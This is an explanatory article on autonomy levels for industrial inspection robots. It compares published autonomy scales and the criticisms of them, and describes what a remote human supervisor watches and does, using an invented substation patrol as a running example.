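# Autonomy levels for inspection robots and the responsibilities of their human supervisors

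## What does an inspection robot do, and what is left to its supervisor?

An inspection robot takes a person's place in collecting evidence of the condition of equipment or a structure. It carries cameras and other sensors past a transformer, along a pipeline or around the leg of an oil platform. People or software then search the recordings for leaks, corrosion, overheating and wear. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) treat manipulation, such as turning valves or repairing a fault, as a different and harder kind of work than inspection. A person remains responsible for the robot while it works, often from a control room many kilometres away.

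Inspection robots differ most visibly in how they reach the equipment. Ground robots use wheels, tracks or legs. Legs suit plants built for people, where there are stairs to climb and kerbs and pipes to step over. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) calls inspection and monitoring the main business case for four-legged machines. At the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in Singapore, two four-legged Spot robots patrol the service areas beneath the production floors. Their maker, Boston Dynamics (2026), reported in November that the pair had covered nearly 900 kilometres and completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with 99% of missions successful. That is roughly 200 inspections per robot per day, or about one for every ten metres walked. The company did not say how often a person had to help.

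State Grid, one of China's two big grid companies, plans to buy 8,500 robots, 5,000 of them four-legged, for about 6.8 billion yuan, according to *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (林, 2026).

Drones can reach power lines, turbine blades and the undersides of platforms, but their batteries limit them to short flights. In Kunming, China, drones patrol the power lines and robot dogs check the substations, as Xinhua's *روبوتات تفحص شبكة الكهرباء في الصين* (2026) showed in August.

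The two main kinds of underwater robot are the remotely operated vehicle, which is usually connected to a ship by cable and has a human pilot, and the autonomous underwater vehicle, which follows a planned mission without a cable. The engineering company Saipem has completed acceptance tests of an autonomous vehicle, FlatFish, with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. MarineLink's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* reported that FlatFish inspected structures and pipelines and measured wall thickness on fully autonomous missions. Petrobras has approved the project's final phase, so FlatFish is not yet in routine service.

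Crawling robots grip a surface with wheels, tracks or magnets and travel through pipes or up the walls of tanks, where other inspection robots do not fit or cannot get close enough.

### Three jobs in every inspection

Every inspection, whether by a person or a robot, involves moving to the right place, collecting the data, and judging what the data show.

Moving means following the route, avoiding obstacles, staying upright or airborne, and returning to the charger. Collecting means pointing the right sensor at the right object from a useful distance and angle. A robot can follow its route perfectly and still fail at collecting, for example by photographing the wrong gauge or blurring the photograph. Judging starts with turning the picture into a reading, such as 62 degrees. The harder part is deciding whether 62 degrees is normal for that machine on that night, and whether anyone should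 drive out to look.

Engineers can automate each job to a different degree, and they do not always start with movement. *Avangrid Pilots Mobile Robot Dog to Advance Substation Inspections with Artificial Intelligence* (T&D World, 2024) describes a trial of Spot that the American utility Avangrid planned at two Connecticut substations. An operator on site would at first control the robot with a tablet, which could also set up missions for it to walk by itself. The trial would also test software that read the gauges and identified damaged equipment, so part of the judging could be automatic while a person still drove the robot.

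LS Electric took the opposite order, deploying the robots first at its transformer factory in Busan, South Korea. Two Spot robots have patrolled there in regular operation since September 2026, and some of their visual checks use AI. But the company has not yet built the AI model meant to analyse the data they gather, according to The Korea Times' *LS Electric deploys robotic dogs to drive smart factory automation in Busan* (2026).

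Reading instruments is the part of judging that has been automated fastest. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026) reported in April that Boston Dynamics has built Google's Gemini Robotics AI into Spot so that the robot can read industrial gauges automatically. A robot that reads every dial correctly may still leave it entirely to a person to decide what the readings mean for the plant.

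Calling an inspection robot "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without saying which job it does alone. A *level of autonomy* is a grade for how much of a task the robot decides and does without a person. There are several scales of these levels, and Fisher and colleagues warn that anyone using one should say which one it is.

Korea Western Power forecasts that rounds by its four-legged robot will replace 37% of the existing inspection work at its Gimpo heat and power plant and save about 7,300 hours a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *지능형 발전 운영 구축… 年 21억 경제효과 기대*. If the forecast is right, people will still do nearly two thirds of the inspection work. The company expects them to spend the time they gain on maintenance and accident prevention.

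### An invented substation

In this invented example, a legged robot is stationed at an unstaffed electrical substation. On each two-hour round, it inspects 60 points, including gauges, cable connections and cooling fans. It completes four rounds in an eight-hour night, which gives 240 readings. Its supervisor works in a distant control room.

| The invented substation | |
|---|---|
| Inspection points per round | 60 |
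| Length of a round | 2 hours |
| Rounds per night | 4, over 8 hours |
| Readings per night | 60 × 4 = 240 |
| Average time per point, walking included | 120 ÷ 60 = 2 minutes |

The job in the example is a realistic size, since each Singapore robot does about 200 inspections a day, but its pace is slow. DEEP Robotics (2025), a Chinese manufacturer, claims that its X30 robot checks 120 items at a real substation in under 35 minutes, or about one every 17 seconds, and that a person on foot needs nearly two hours. A supervisor of such a robot would receive readings much faster than the supervisor in the example.

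If the robot matched the 99% success rate from Singapore on this site, and each round counted as one mission, it would fail only about once every 25 nights at four rounds a night.

The example specifies the robot's route and timing, but not how the robot and its supervisor divide the work. The robot could collect the 240 readings while the supervisor steers its every step, watches it walk by itself, or does other work until an alert sounds.

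### The supervisor's part

The *supervisor* is the person responsible for a robot during its mission, whether they drive it or only monitor it. The *operating organisation* is the company or public body that runs the robots and employs the supervisor. The common word "operator" can mean either the person at the controls or the organisation.

In *teleoperation* the supervisor controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. At the substation, the supervisor would spend eight hours steering the robot by video between the transformers and stopping at each of the 60 points to aim the camera. Offshore, this kind of control has begun to move from ships to land. Offshore Engineer's *ACUA, Forssea Complete Remote ROV-USV Trials* (2026) describes trials in which people in a shore control centre launched, drove and recovered an underwater robot carried by a crewless boat.

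In *supervised autonomy*, the robot carries out a task by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone at an oil platform. The supervisor marks an area to inspect, onboard software plans and flies the route, and the autopilot makes the small corrections that are difficult for a remote pilot. During the flight, the drone sends pictures and vehicle data to the supervisor, who follows its progress and makes the key decisions.

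An *intervention* is any action by the supervisor that changes what the robot is doing during a mission. Sending the robot back for a second photograph is an intervention, and so is telling it to skip a blocked path. If the supervisor assumes direct control, for instance to back the robot out of a gap between two cabinets, the intervention is a *takeover*. (The subsea industry also says "intervention" for physical work on underwater equipment, which is something else.)

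*Workload* is the demand that a task places on a person's time and attention. Teleoperating the substation robot would take up nearly all of the supervisor's time. Monitoring it might demand very little until the robot gets stuck, and then suddenly a great deal.

*Situational awareness*, in the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. On the night in the invented example, the supervisor perceives that one cable connection is at 70 degrees. The two neighbouring connections carry the same current but are at 45, so the supervisor understands that the joint has probably worked loose, and anticipates that it will get hotter when demand rises in the morning.

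The supervisor of an inspection robot needs this awareness of both the plant and the robot at the same time. A battery charge of 30% may be unremarkable on a normal route, but if a detour has used up the reserve, the robot will not get through the remaining inspection points. A supervisor studying a suspicious thermal image can easily miss that, and may pay little attention to the images while guiding the robot past an obstacle.

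### What distance takes away

An experienced inspector on foot notices many things that are not on any checklist, such as the smell of hot insulation, a change in the pitch of a transformer's hum, or a tremor in the floor from a worn pump. The inspector also notices a gate left open, fresh tyre marks, or a new puddle that may be oil or rain. A supervisor in a control room learns of these things only if a sensor detects them and a communications link transmits the data. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that, in remote control generally, the supervisor's dependence on sensors and feedback from the remote site hampers situational awareness.

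Sensors can restore part of the loss. The robots in Busan record noise and vibration from pumps and motors as well as heat. The one at Gimpo carries a thermal camera and ultrasonic and gas detectors, and sends its data to the plant's control system, according to Segye Ilbo's *로봇이 현장 점검, 실시간 이상 진단… 진화하는 발전소*. Machines can also relay touch. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, a remotely controlled manipulator called MASCOT transmitted the forces on its arms back to the operator's hands.

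Such instruments can detect some things that people cannot, and a thermal camera can pick out a warm joint from across a yard. They are a poor substitute for unplanned observation, though, because somebody has to decide beforehand which sensors the robot will carry and where it will point them. If the only sign of a fault is a smell between two inspection points, the data will not show it. The supervisor may also receive the readings one at a time, without the surrounding context that would help to explain them, which can make a finding harder to judge.

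### Trading safety for effectiveness, and back

Fisher and colleagues argue for accepting distance despite its serious drawbacks. Their argument considers how safety and effectiveness each change as people hand more of the work to a machine.

Under direct control, an inspector stands near the equipment and holds, for example, a camera on a pole. The inspector has good control but is exposed to the same radiation, height or high voltage as the equipment. Moving the inspector to a remote console removes that danger but makes the work less effective, because fast and accurate remote control is extremely difficult. Signals arrive late, cameras show too little, and stress rises because a mistake that no one can correct at the remote site may shut down the whole system. Remote control can also take many people, such as the team of five that controlled MASCOT.

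More autonomy may then restore the lost effectiveness, because a robot that corrects its own footing does not wait for a signal to travel to a control room and back. But Fisher and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous system has no human to fall back on for difficult decisions, so engineers must verify it far more strictly before they let it work.

Fisher and colleagues chart how safety and effectiveness change across four stages: direct control, remote control, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. The chart is a sketch with no units or measured points, and they describe the views behind it as "often anecdotal".

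The claim about safety is the easier one to accept, as long as it means the inspector's safety, because a person who is not in the reactor hall cannot receive a radiation dose there. Whether the plant is also safer depends on whether the robot catches the faults a person would have caught, which the sketch does not cover.

The claimed dip in effectiveness is less certain, because it depends on what is measured. Fisher and colleagues switch between "effectiveness" and "efficiency", but a slow inspection can still find every fault, and an inspection with slower individual steps can still take less time overall. The subsea contractor DeepOcean recently supervised an underwater robot in the Norwegian Sea from an onshore centre in Haugesund. The job was a subsea intervention that included subsea crane operations, not an inspection, but an inspection run from shore could save time in the same way.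 Offshore magazine's *ROV operations advancing through remote execution and newbuild investment* reported that a shift supervisor and an engineer would normally have spent 14 days offshore, but the work took one 12-hour shift. Even if the robot had moved more clumsily than with a pilot on board, the two specialists would still have saved many days. The operation still needed a vessel in the field, with a second robot run from it.

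DEEP Robotics' figure of 35 minutes against two hours fits the recovery through autonomy shown in the sketch. However, the figure comes from the manufacturer and compares the robot with a person on foot. Testing the whole curve would require inspecting the same site in all four ways and counting the faults that each way found and missed.

The human fallback also disappears gradually. Under supervised autonomy, a person in the control room still has the authority to step in, but how useful that is depends on what the person knows at the time. Suppose the substation robot stops halfway through its third round. The supervisor has been on shift for five hours, and 150 readings have come in, none of which needed action. The supervisor now has to work out where the robot is, why it stopped, and whether it is safe to move, using a camera image and a few status lines.

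## How are levels of robot autonomy defined?

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed many scales of robot autonomy, and the scales measure different things. Some are based on who makes the decisions, some account for the difficulty of the task, and one measures how long the robot can operate without help. So the same robot can rank high on one scale and low on another.

Grading the substation robot requires specifying how it and its supervisor divide the work. Suppose the robot leaves its dock on schedule, walks the route, steps around obstacles and aims its camera without help. Software converts each thermal image into a temperature and highlights anything above 65 degrees. The supervisor decides what a highlighted reading means and can order a second image or send a technician. About once a night, the robot meets something it cannot get past, such as a cable drum left on the path,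 then stops and signals for help.

### Who makes the decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. It described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing the whole task without the person. Later authors usually quote a condensed version of the original three-page table. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, grouped the condensed levels into four stages, as the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) shows.

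| Level | What the computer does | Stage in the shipping version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Smart |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Smart |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Smart |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Smart |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Semi-autonomy |
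| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Semi-autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Autonomy |

Up to level 6, the scale measures the computer's authority over a decision. The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the supervisor is away, a level 5 robot waits, whereas a level 6 robot goes ahead once the time for a veto runs out. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's authority hardly changes, and the levels differ mainly in how much the computer tells the supervisor.

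The substation robot is at level 7 when it steps around a puddle and logs the detour. It is at level 1 when it reports the hot cable connection, because the software does not propose a response. This rating seems too low, since the software helped the supervisor by picking out one hot connection from 240 readings. The condensed scale starts at the point where somebody has to choose among options, so it does not count help that comes earlier.

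### Four functions, graded separately

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

The model fits the three jobs of an inspection only if each job is graded as a separate task. Walking involves all four functions at almost every step, since the robot has to see the obstacle, work out where it is, choose a way around it and move its legs. Dealing with a hot connection involves the same four functions, but the result is very different.

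| Function | Walking the route | Dealing with a hot connection |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the robot's sensors scan the path | High: the robot aims the camera and takes the image |
| Analysing it | High: software locates the obstacle | Partial: software calculates a temperature and applies a fixed limit |
| Choosing what to do | High: software picks the detour | Low: the supervisor decides |
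| Carrying it out | High: the robot walks | Low: a technician repairs the joint |

The software's help is only partial because it can miss a loose joint that stays below the temperature limit. The connection in the example was at 70 degrees with its neighbours at 45, and the software would highlight it because 70 is above the limit. On a cold night with less current, the same joint might be at 60 and its neighbours at 35. The 25-degree gap would be just as suspicious, but the software would highlight nothing, and the supervisor would have to notice it unaided.

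Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate. A designer first considers how a given degree of automation would affect people's workload and situational awareness, whether they would trust the machine too much, and which skills they may lose. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. At the substation, ignoring a loose joint could lead to a failed connection, and a false alarm could send a technician on an unnecessary trip in the middle of the night. A designer might reasonably improve the software's analysis, for example by comparing neighbouring connections, and still leave the decision to a person.

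The classification society Bureau Veritas used almost the same four functions in its 2019 guidelines for autonomous ships, which the National Academies also reproduce, but combined them into a single scale of five degrees, A0 to A4. At A1 the system gathers and analyses information while a person decides and acts, which is close to the handling of the hot connection. Walking the route is nearer to A3, where the system does all four and keeps the person informed. The only difference at A4 is that the system tells the person nothing except in an emergency. Even grading the four functions separately would therefore not show whether the system keeps its supervisor informed, which a supervisor would want to know.

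### Sensing, planning and acting

The 1978 and 2000 scales cover automation in general. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*. They define ten levels according to whether sensing, planning and acting are each done by the person, the robot or both. The levels range from manual work through teleoperation to full autonomy.

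Several of the middle levels apply to inspection. In "assisted teleoperation" a person drives, but the robot steers away if it is about to hit something. In "batch processing" the person sets the plan and the robot carries it out. Under "shared control with robot initiative" the robot does the whole task and asks a person for new goals or plans when it has difficulty. Under "supervisory control", which is higher on the scale, the robot senses, plans and acts while a person continuously monitors it and can override it.

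The substation robot's walking is at the seventh level, shared control with robot initiative, because the robot calls for help nightly. If following up a hot connection means taking a second image, that task is closer to the fourth level, batch processing, because the supervisor decides that the image is needed and the robot takes it.

The procedure for choosing a level starts from the task. The designer asks:

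1. What is the robot to do, how much depends on doing it correctly, who answers for the outcome, and how complicated are the surroundings?
2. Which parts of the sensing, planning and acting should the robot do?
3. How well can it actually do them?
4. Which level does that amount to?
5. What will that level do to the people who work with the robot, for example to their trust, workload and situational awareness?

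The second and third questions can have different answers. The substation robot could easily open a circuit breaker if someone connected it to the controls, but a wrong command could cut off a town's power, so the operating organisation may not want the robot to do this.

People seem to make similar distinctions without a procedure. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants worked with several household robots and mostly gave them full autonomy for vacuuming and tidying away toys. Some switched to semi-autonomy for throwing out rubbish, which was about as physically demanding as tidying toys but sometimes required a person to confirm that an object was rubbish. Participants also switched when a task became physically harder. Although this was a household study, the rubbish problem closely resembles the hot connection, because the robot can handle the object well enough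 but there is doubt about what the object is.

### The task and its surroundings

A robot that walks unaided across a flat yard has achieved less than one that walks unaided through a collapsed building. None of the scales discussed so far scores the difficulty of the environment separately, although Beer and colleagues consider it when choosing a level.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on a scale called ALFUS in 2003. More than 20 government organisations attended the first workshop. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) describe three axes: how independent the system is of people, how complex its mission is, and how complex its environment is. The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". The new name is clumsy but more accurate,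 because it makes context part of what is being graded.

The substation robot scores high on independence during its rounds, but its mission is fairly simple, with a fixed route and 60 known points, and its fenced yard is an easy environment except when it snows. A robot searching a smoke-filled cable tunnel might request help five times an hour and still be more capable. ALFUS can record both the tunnel robot's need for help and the difficulty of its work, whereas a single scale of autonomy would rank it below the substation robot.

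The drawback of this framework is its complexity. To produce one overall score, an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give a metre of snow relative to an unfamiliar route. Huang and colleagues list both the weighting of scores and the overlap among the axes as issues with the framework. For instance, a cable tunnel makes both the environment and the mission harder, so a careless evaluator could count the same difficulty twice.

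ALFUS also has four simpler operating modes, which the National Academies quote: remote control by direct sight, teleoperation through sensors, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous system works by itself between interactions with a person. A fully autonomous one completes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without intervention. By these definitions, the substation robot could be fully autonomous on a night when nothing blocks its path and semi-autonomous, with the same software, on a night when somebody leaves the cable drum in its way.

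Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024) proposed autonomy levels for aerial robots that also take account of environmental complexity, and they call the environment one of the biggest challenges in classifying a drone. A drone that flies itself along an open power line may be unable to do so inside a storage tank, where it has walls on every side and no satellite positioning. All but one of the eight authors work for the company Exyn Technologies. They acknowledge that their proposal is "yet another level definition", but hope the industry will agree on it.

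### Time between interventions

The most practical scale for staffing a control room comes from farming. Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell grade a field robot by how long it usually works before a person has to intervene. No-Till Farmer describes their levels in detail, and *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, a set of slides by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, includes a short table of them.

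| Level | The supervisor's situation | Label | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives the robot throughout | Full manual teleoperation | None given |
| 1 | Keeps the robot in sight | Hands off | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stays on site or nearby and monitors | Eyes off | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversees many robots | Mind off | 8 hours |
| 4 | Is not on site | Monitoring off | 3 days |
| 5 | Has robots that learn and improve by themselves | Development off | More than 3 days |

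By design, the scale does not depend on how a robot works internally. A buyer can check a robot's level with a clock and a logbook, and use the result to estimate how many people the robots will need. A related measure, neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Chowdhary and Soman founded EarthSense, a farm-robot company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but others can easily repeat the measurement.

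In *ADAPT* (2025), for example, an autonomous forklift on a construction site loaded 84 pallets during 303 minutes of autonomous operation and needed 25 manual interventions, or about one every 12 minutes. That interval is longer than level 1's five minutes but far short of level 2's hour. Manual control took 13 minutes in total, or about half a minute per intervention.

The same data also show how easily the grade can change. The forklift needed 5.9 interventions an hour in sunny weather and 2.5 in rain, so the average interval between them was about 10 minutes in sun and 24 in rain. With only 25 events, the difference may be partly chance, but a buyer who tested the forklift on a wet day could still get a misleadingly good result. Around two thirds of the interventions came from the collision-avoidance software, which required a person's clearance for every possible collision. If the designers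 had let the forklift proceed without that clearance, and nothing else had changed, the average interval would have grown to more than half an hour, although the forklift would have been no better at recognising obstacles and possibly more dangerous.

An average can also hide when a robot needs help. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) used the mean time and mean distance between interventions to assess a legged robot that surveyed trees. The safety operator's interventions were usually rare and short, but they tended to come in quick succession in some parts of a mission. A supervisor who expects one call an hour may instead get none all morning and then six within ten minutes at one difficult spot.

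The supervisor's habits also affect the measurement. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced participants gave a robot more time to explore by itself and stepped in only when they saw inefficiency or failure. One participant of intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. A more nervous supervisor would have stepped in, making the robot look less autonomous. Tests that use this scale therefore need a rule for when to step in, or at least the same supervisors throughout.

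The substation robot requests help once per eight-hour night shift, which puts it at level 3 if only working hours count. But it is idle during the day, so 24 hours pass between requests, and measured by elapsed time it is at level 4. The description of level 4 also fits it better, since the site is unstaffed and the robot finds its own dock. If it needed help only once every 25 nights, the failure rate taken earlier from the Singapore robots, its interval would qualify for level 5, even though it does not learn from one night to the next.

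A bigger gap is that the scale does not cover the work of judging what the robot finds. A supervisor who looks at a thermal image and decides that it shows nothing harmful has not intervened, because the robot carries on as before. But spending 30 seconds on each of the 240 readings takes two hours a night. Time between interventions reflects most of the human work for a farm robot that pulls weeds, but it may reflect less than half for an inspection robot, whose whole product is information.

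A robot can also be skilled without being independent. The review *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019) describes four levels. A robot at the third can perform complex tasks as well as a human but still needs continuous supervision. Only at the fourth is it as reliable as a human expert and able to decide when to consult one. A robot that reads gauges correctly 99 times in 100 might be as accurate as some technicians and still need supervision, because nobody knows in advance which reading will be wrong.

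### One robot, several grades

| Scale | Walking the route | Dealing with a hot connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 of 10: acts, then informs | Level 1 of 10: the person decides |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on all four functions | High, partial, low, low |
| Bureau Veritas | About A3 | About A1 |
| Beer and colleagues | Shared control with robot initiative, 7th of 10 | Batch processing, 4th of 10 |
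| ALFUS | High independence, simple mission, easy surroundings | Low independence, harder mission |
| Chowdhary, Soman and Driggs-Campbell | Level 3 or 4 of 5 | No grade |

The large difference is between the two columns. A salesperson could truthfully call this robot highly autonomous, even though its supervisor could point out that it leaves every important decision to a person.

Two of the scales place walking at the seventh of ten levels, but this is a coincidence because level seven means something different on each. On the 1978 scale, it means that the computer acts before it informs anyone. On the scale by Beer and colleagues, it means that the robot asks for help when it is in difficulty, and a robot could easily do one without the other.

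Continuous monitoring goes with a high level of autonomy on one scale and a low level on the other. If a robot never needed help but the site's owner still insisted on a person watching it for the whole round, Beer and colleagues would call this supervisory control, the level just below full autonomy. The field-robot scale includes the need for continuous monitoring in its description of level 2. The first scale grades what the robot does and the second grades what the person has to do, so averaging the two or converting between them with a table would be a mistake.

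### The case against levels

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended that the Pentagon abandon them. The board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

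Part of its reasoning is that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. A system can therefore be at several levels at once. For example, while the substation robot walks at level 7, the image it took a minute earlier is waiting at level 1. The division can also change between phases of a mission, as when a drone takes off by itself but a pilot lands it.

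The task force also complained that when a programme's goal is to reach the next level, engineers work on the computer's functions and neglect the person who has to work with them. The Defense Science Board blamed this habit for brittle systems and said the armed forces had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The same could happen at a substation. An operating organisation might buy the robot for its level 4 walking and only afterwards realise that someone has to spend two hours a night looking at 240 images.

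The task force proposed examining a design from three perspectives instead of using levels. The first is who uses the autonomy, from the person controlling the vehicle to the commander of the whole mission. The second is how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as efficiency against thoroughness. None of the level scales would prompt a designer to consider, for example, that a robot that keeps strictly to its schedule of 60 points is efficient but may walk past a connection that needs ten more minutes.

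The task force relied on briefings, site visits and its review of studies, and it finished gathering information in 2011. It did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not, so levels may have been a symptom of machine-centred design as much as a cause. These limits do not affect its logical point that one number cannot describe several functions that people and computers share in different ways.

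In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) separates three things that people confuse when they call a machine autonomous: its relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the kind of decision it makes. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that work without a person once activated, but the landmine is far more dangerous. Likewise, two robots that act and then inform their supervisor are at the same level of the 1978 scale, even if one takes an extra photograph and the other opens a circuit breaker.

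Another objection is that a ladder assumes the person must lose any control the computer gains. Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and computer automation as separate and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The substation robot could have both, walking entirely by itself while the supervisor has a reliable stop button, a clear map and the power to change the route partway through. Removing the stop button would move the robot up some of the scales without making it any better at walking.

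Researchers in human-robot interaction have also criticized scales with a single dimension. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* finds that precise definitions of autonomy in the field have mostly graded only human involvement, and names the work of Beer and Huang as examples. The criticism is fair to the ten-level scale and to the simple operating modes that people tend to quote from ALFUS. It is less fair to ALFUS as a whole, which has two axes besides human involvement.

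A more serious problem is that levels may not predict how people will perform. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a degree of automation by its effects on people, which requires knowing those effects. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They see a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations, and want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real workplaces. If they are right, a designer who knows that the hot connection is at level 1 knows who decides, but very little about whether that person will decide well.

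### Why levels survive

Defenders of autonomy levels can accept much of this criticism, because most of it concerns only one use of the levels. The Defense Science Board itself described Sheridan's original scheme as a vocabulary for the state of interaction between person and machine at a given moment. It objected to people using that vocabulary as a plan for building ever more autonomous vehicles.

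A shared vocabulary is useful when two organisations have to agree on something. Huang and colleagues intended ALFUS partly for writing specifications and evaluating systems against them. By 2007, two ASTM International standards, a Pentagon safety guide and performance measures for urban search-and-rescue robots had adopted or cited its terminology. The designers of the field-robot scale make a similar case by pointing to the car industry, whose six levels of driving automation let researchers compare systems and give policymakers a framework.

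Rule-makers especially need categories because they have to specify which machines a rule covers. The International Maritime Organization defined four degrees of autonomy for ships and used them to work out which of its existing rules could apply to ships without a crew. These degrees are crude, since the second and third differ only in whether a remotely controlled ship has seafarers on board. That distinction may still be the right one for a safety rule, because it determines whether lifeboats are needed.

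The maritime examples also suggest that rules can use levels without assigning each vessel only one. The International Maritime Organization accepts that a ship may operate at several degrees of autonomy during a single voyage. A 2019 British code of practice for small autonomous vessels has six levels of control and allows functions aboard the same vessel to be at different levels.

Training is a further reason to keep them, and the British levels show why. At the level called "Directed", the vessel may suggest an action but does nothing until the operator permits it. At "Delegated", it announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. Someone who has learned on the first kind of system knows that doing nothing is safe. On the second kind that habit could cause an accident, so an instructor needs a name for the difference. (What the supervisor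 has to watch and do at each level is a larger subject.)

Levels are therefore worth using if each one is stated with a function and a setting. A specification for the substation robot might require it to walk the site's fixed route in dry weather or up to five centimetres of snow, acting first and informing the supervisor afterwards, with no more than one call for help in eight working hours. For thermal images, it might require the software to highlight suspicious readings and leave every decision to the supervisor. An engineer could test both requirements, and a manager could see from the second that someone still has to be there to check the images.

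## What must the supervisor watch and do at each level?

A supervisor's duties depend on how much of the mission the robot runs by itself. At the invented substation, the round of 60 inspection points could run under five arrangements. In teleoperation, the supervisor steers every step. In assisted driving, the supervisor picks each destination, or waypoint, and the robot walks there. In a supervised mission, the robot runs the whole round by itself while the supervisor watches live. Under *management by exception*, the supervisor acts only when the robot raises an alert or asks for help. In an unattended mission, nobody is on call, and a person reviews the results afterwards.

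| Arrangement | What the supervisor watches | Decisions left to the supervisor during the round | What prompts an intervention | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera picture, footing, signal delay | Every movement and every photograph | Nothing separate: the supervisor is already in control | About a second |
| Assisted driving | Planned path, arrival, picture quality | Next destination and camera angle | A bad path, a robot that stops short, a useless picture | Seconds to cancel a path, otherwise no hurry |
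| Mission watched live | Task list, robot's condition, incoming readings | Whether to let the robot carry on | Stalling, skipped points, a strange reading | Seconds to minutes |
| Management by exception | Alerts and questions | Answers to the robot's questions | An alert or a question | Minutes, while the robot waits |
| Unattended mission | Nothing until the robot is back | None | Nothing: nobody is there to act | None during the round |

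The times are estimates for this example. A drone with a short battery life would allow much less.

### Teleoperation

A supervisor who steers has to watch where the robot is going and what the camera shows of the equipment, often on the same screen. Remote work at the Joint European Torus (JET) shows how much support this can take. Operators of its MASCOT manipulator handle parts as well as look at them, so their job is harder than inspection, but they depend just as much on instruments. Nuclear Engineering International described 16 camera angles, a virtual bird's-eye view of the whole vessel, and force feedback accurate to within a few grams. Even so, new operators needed three months of training on average. Teams also rehearsed in a full-scale mock-up, including how to recover from equipment failures. The method is still in use. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning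 of JET* reported in 2024 that operators would eventually use the upgraded system to remove more than 4,000 tiles and components.

The supervisor also has to know how delayed the camera picture is. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a control screen for rescue and inspection robots that displays the frame rate and delay in the corner of each camera view. If the substation robot walks at one metre a second and the picture is half a second late, the robot is half a metre beyond where it appears to be.

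Before the inspection starts, the supervisor checks the battery, cameras and radio link, and makes sure nobody is in the way. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* makes the operator responsible for training bystanders to behave safely around the robot. Afterwards, the supervisor has comparatively little to review, having already looked at every point, but the findings still need writing up.

### Assisted driving between waypoints

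In assisted driving, the supervisor decides where the robot goes and what it looks at, and the robot works out the movements. In Hector's "high-level" mode, for example, the supervisor can send the robot to a waypoint or tell it to look at a particular point from a particular direction. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a similar "task level" in its control system for mixed teams of robots. At this level, a robot can pause its mission at a point of interest until a person supplies a suitable measuring position, because choosing the exact spot takes expert judgement.

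At the substation, the supervisor would click on the map about once every two minutes, check the path the software proposes, and study the last image while the robot walks. If the path looks wrong, the supervisor has a few seconds to cancel it. Most other problems can wait, because the robot stands still at the end of each path.

The main preparation for waypoint driving is a good map, since the robot steers by comparing the map with its sensor readings. Poor readings badly degrade this kind of driving. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control* (Chiou, 2017) reports a pilot experiment with 28 people and a real robot in a maze, in which artificial noise in the laser readings raised the average time for a waypoint-driven run from 518 to 1,154 seconds. The supervisor should therefore watch how accurately the robot is locating itself, as well as whether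 it is moving.

### A mission watched live

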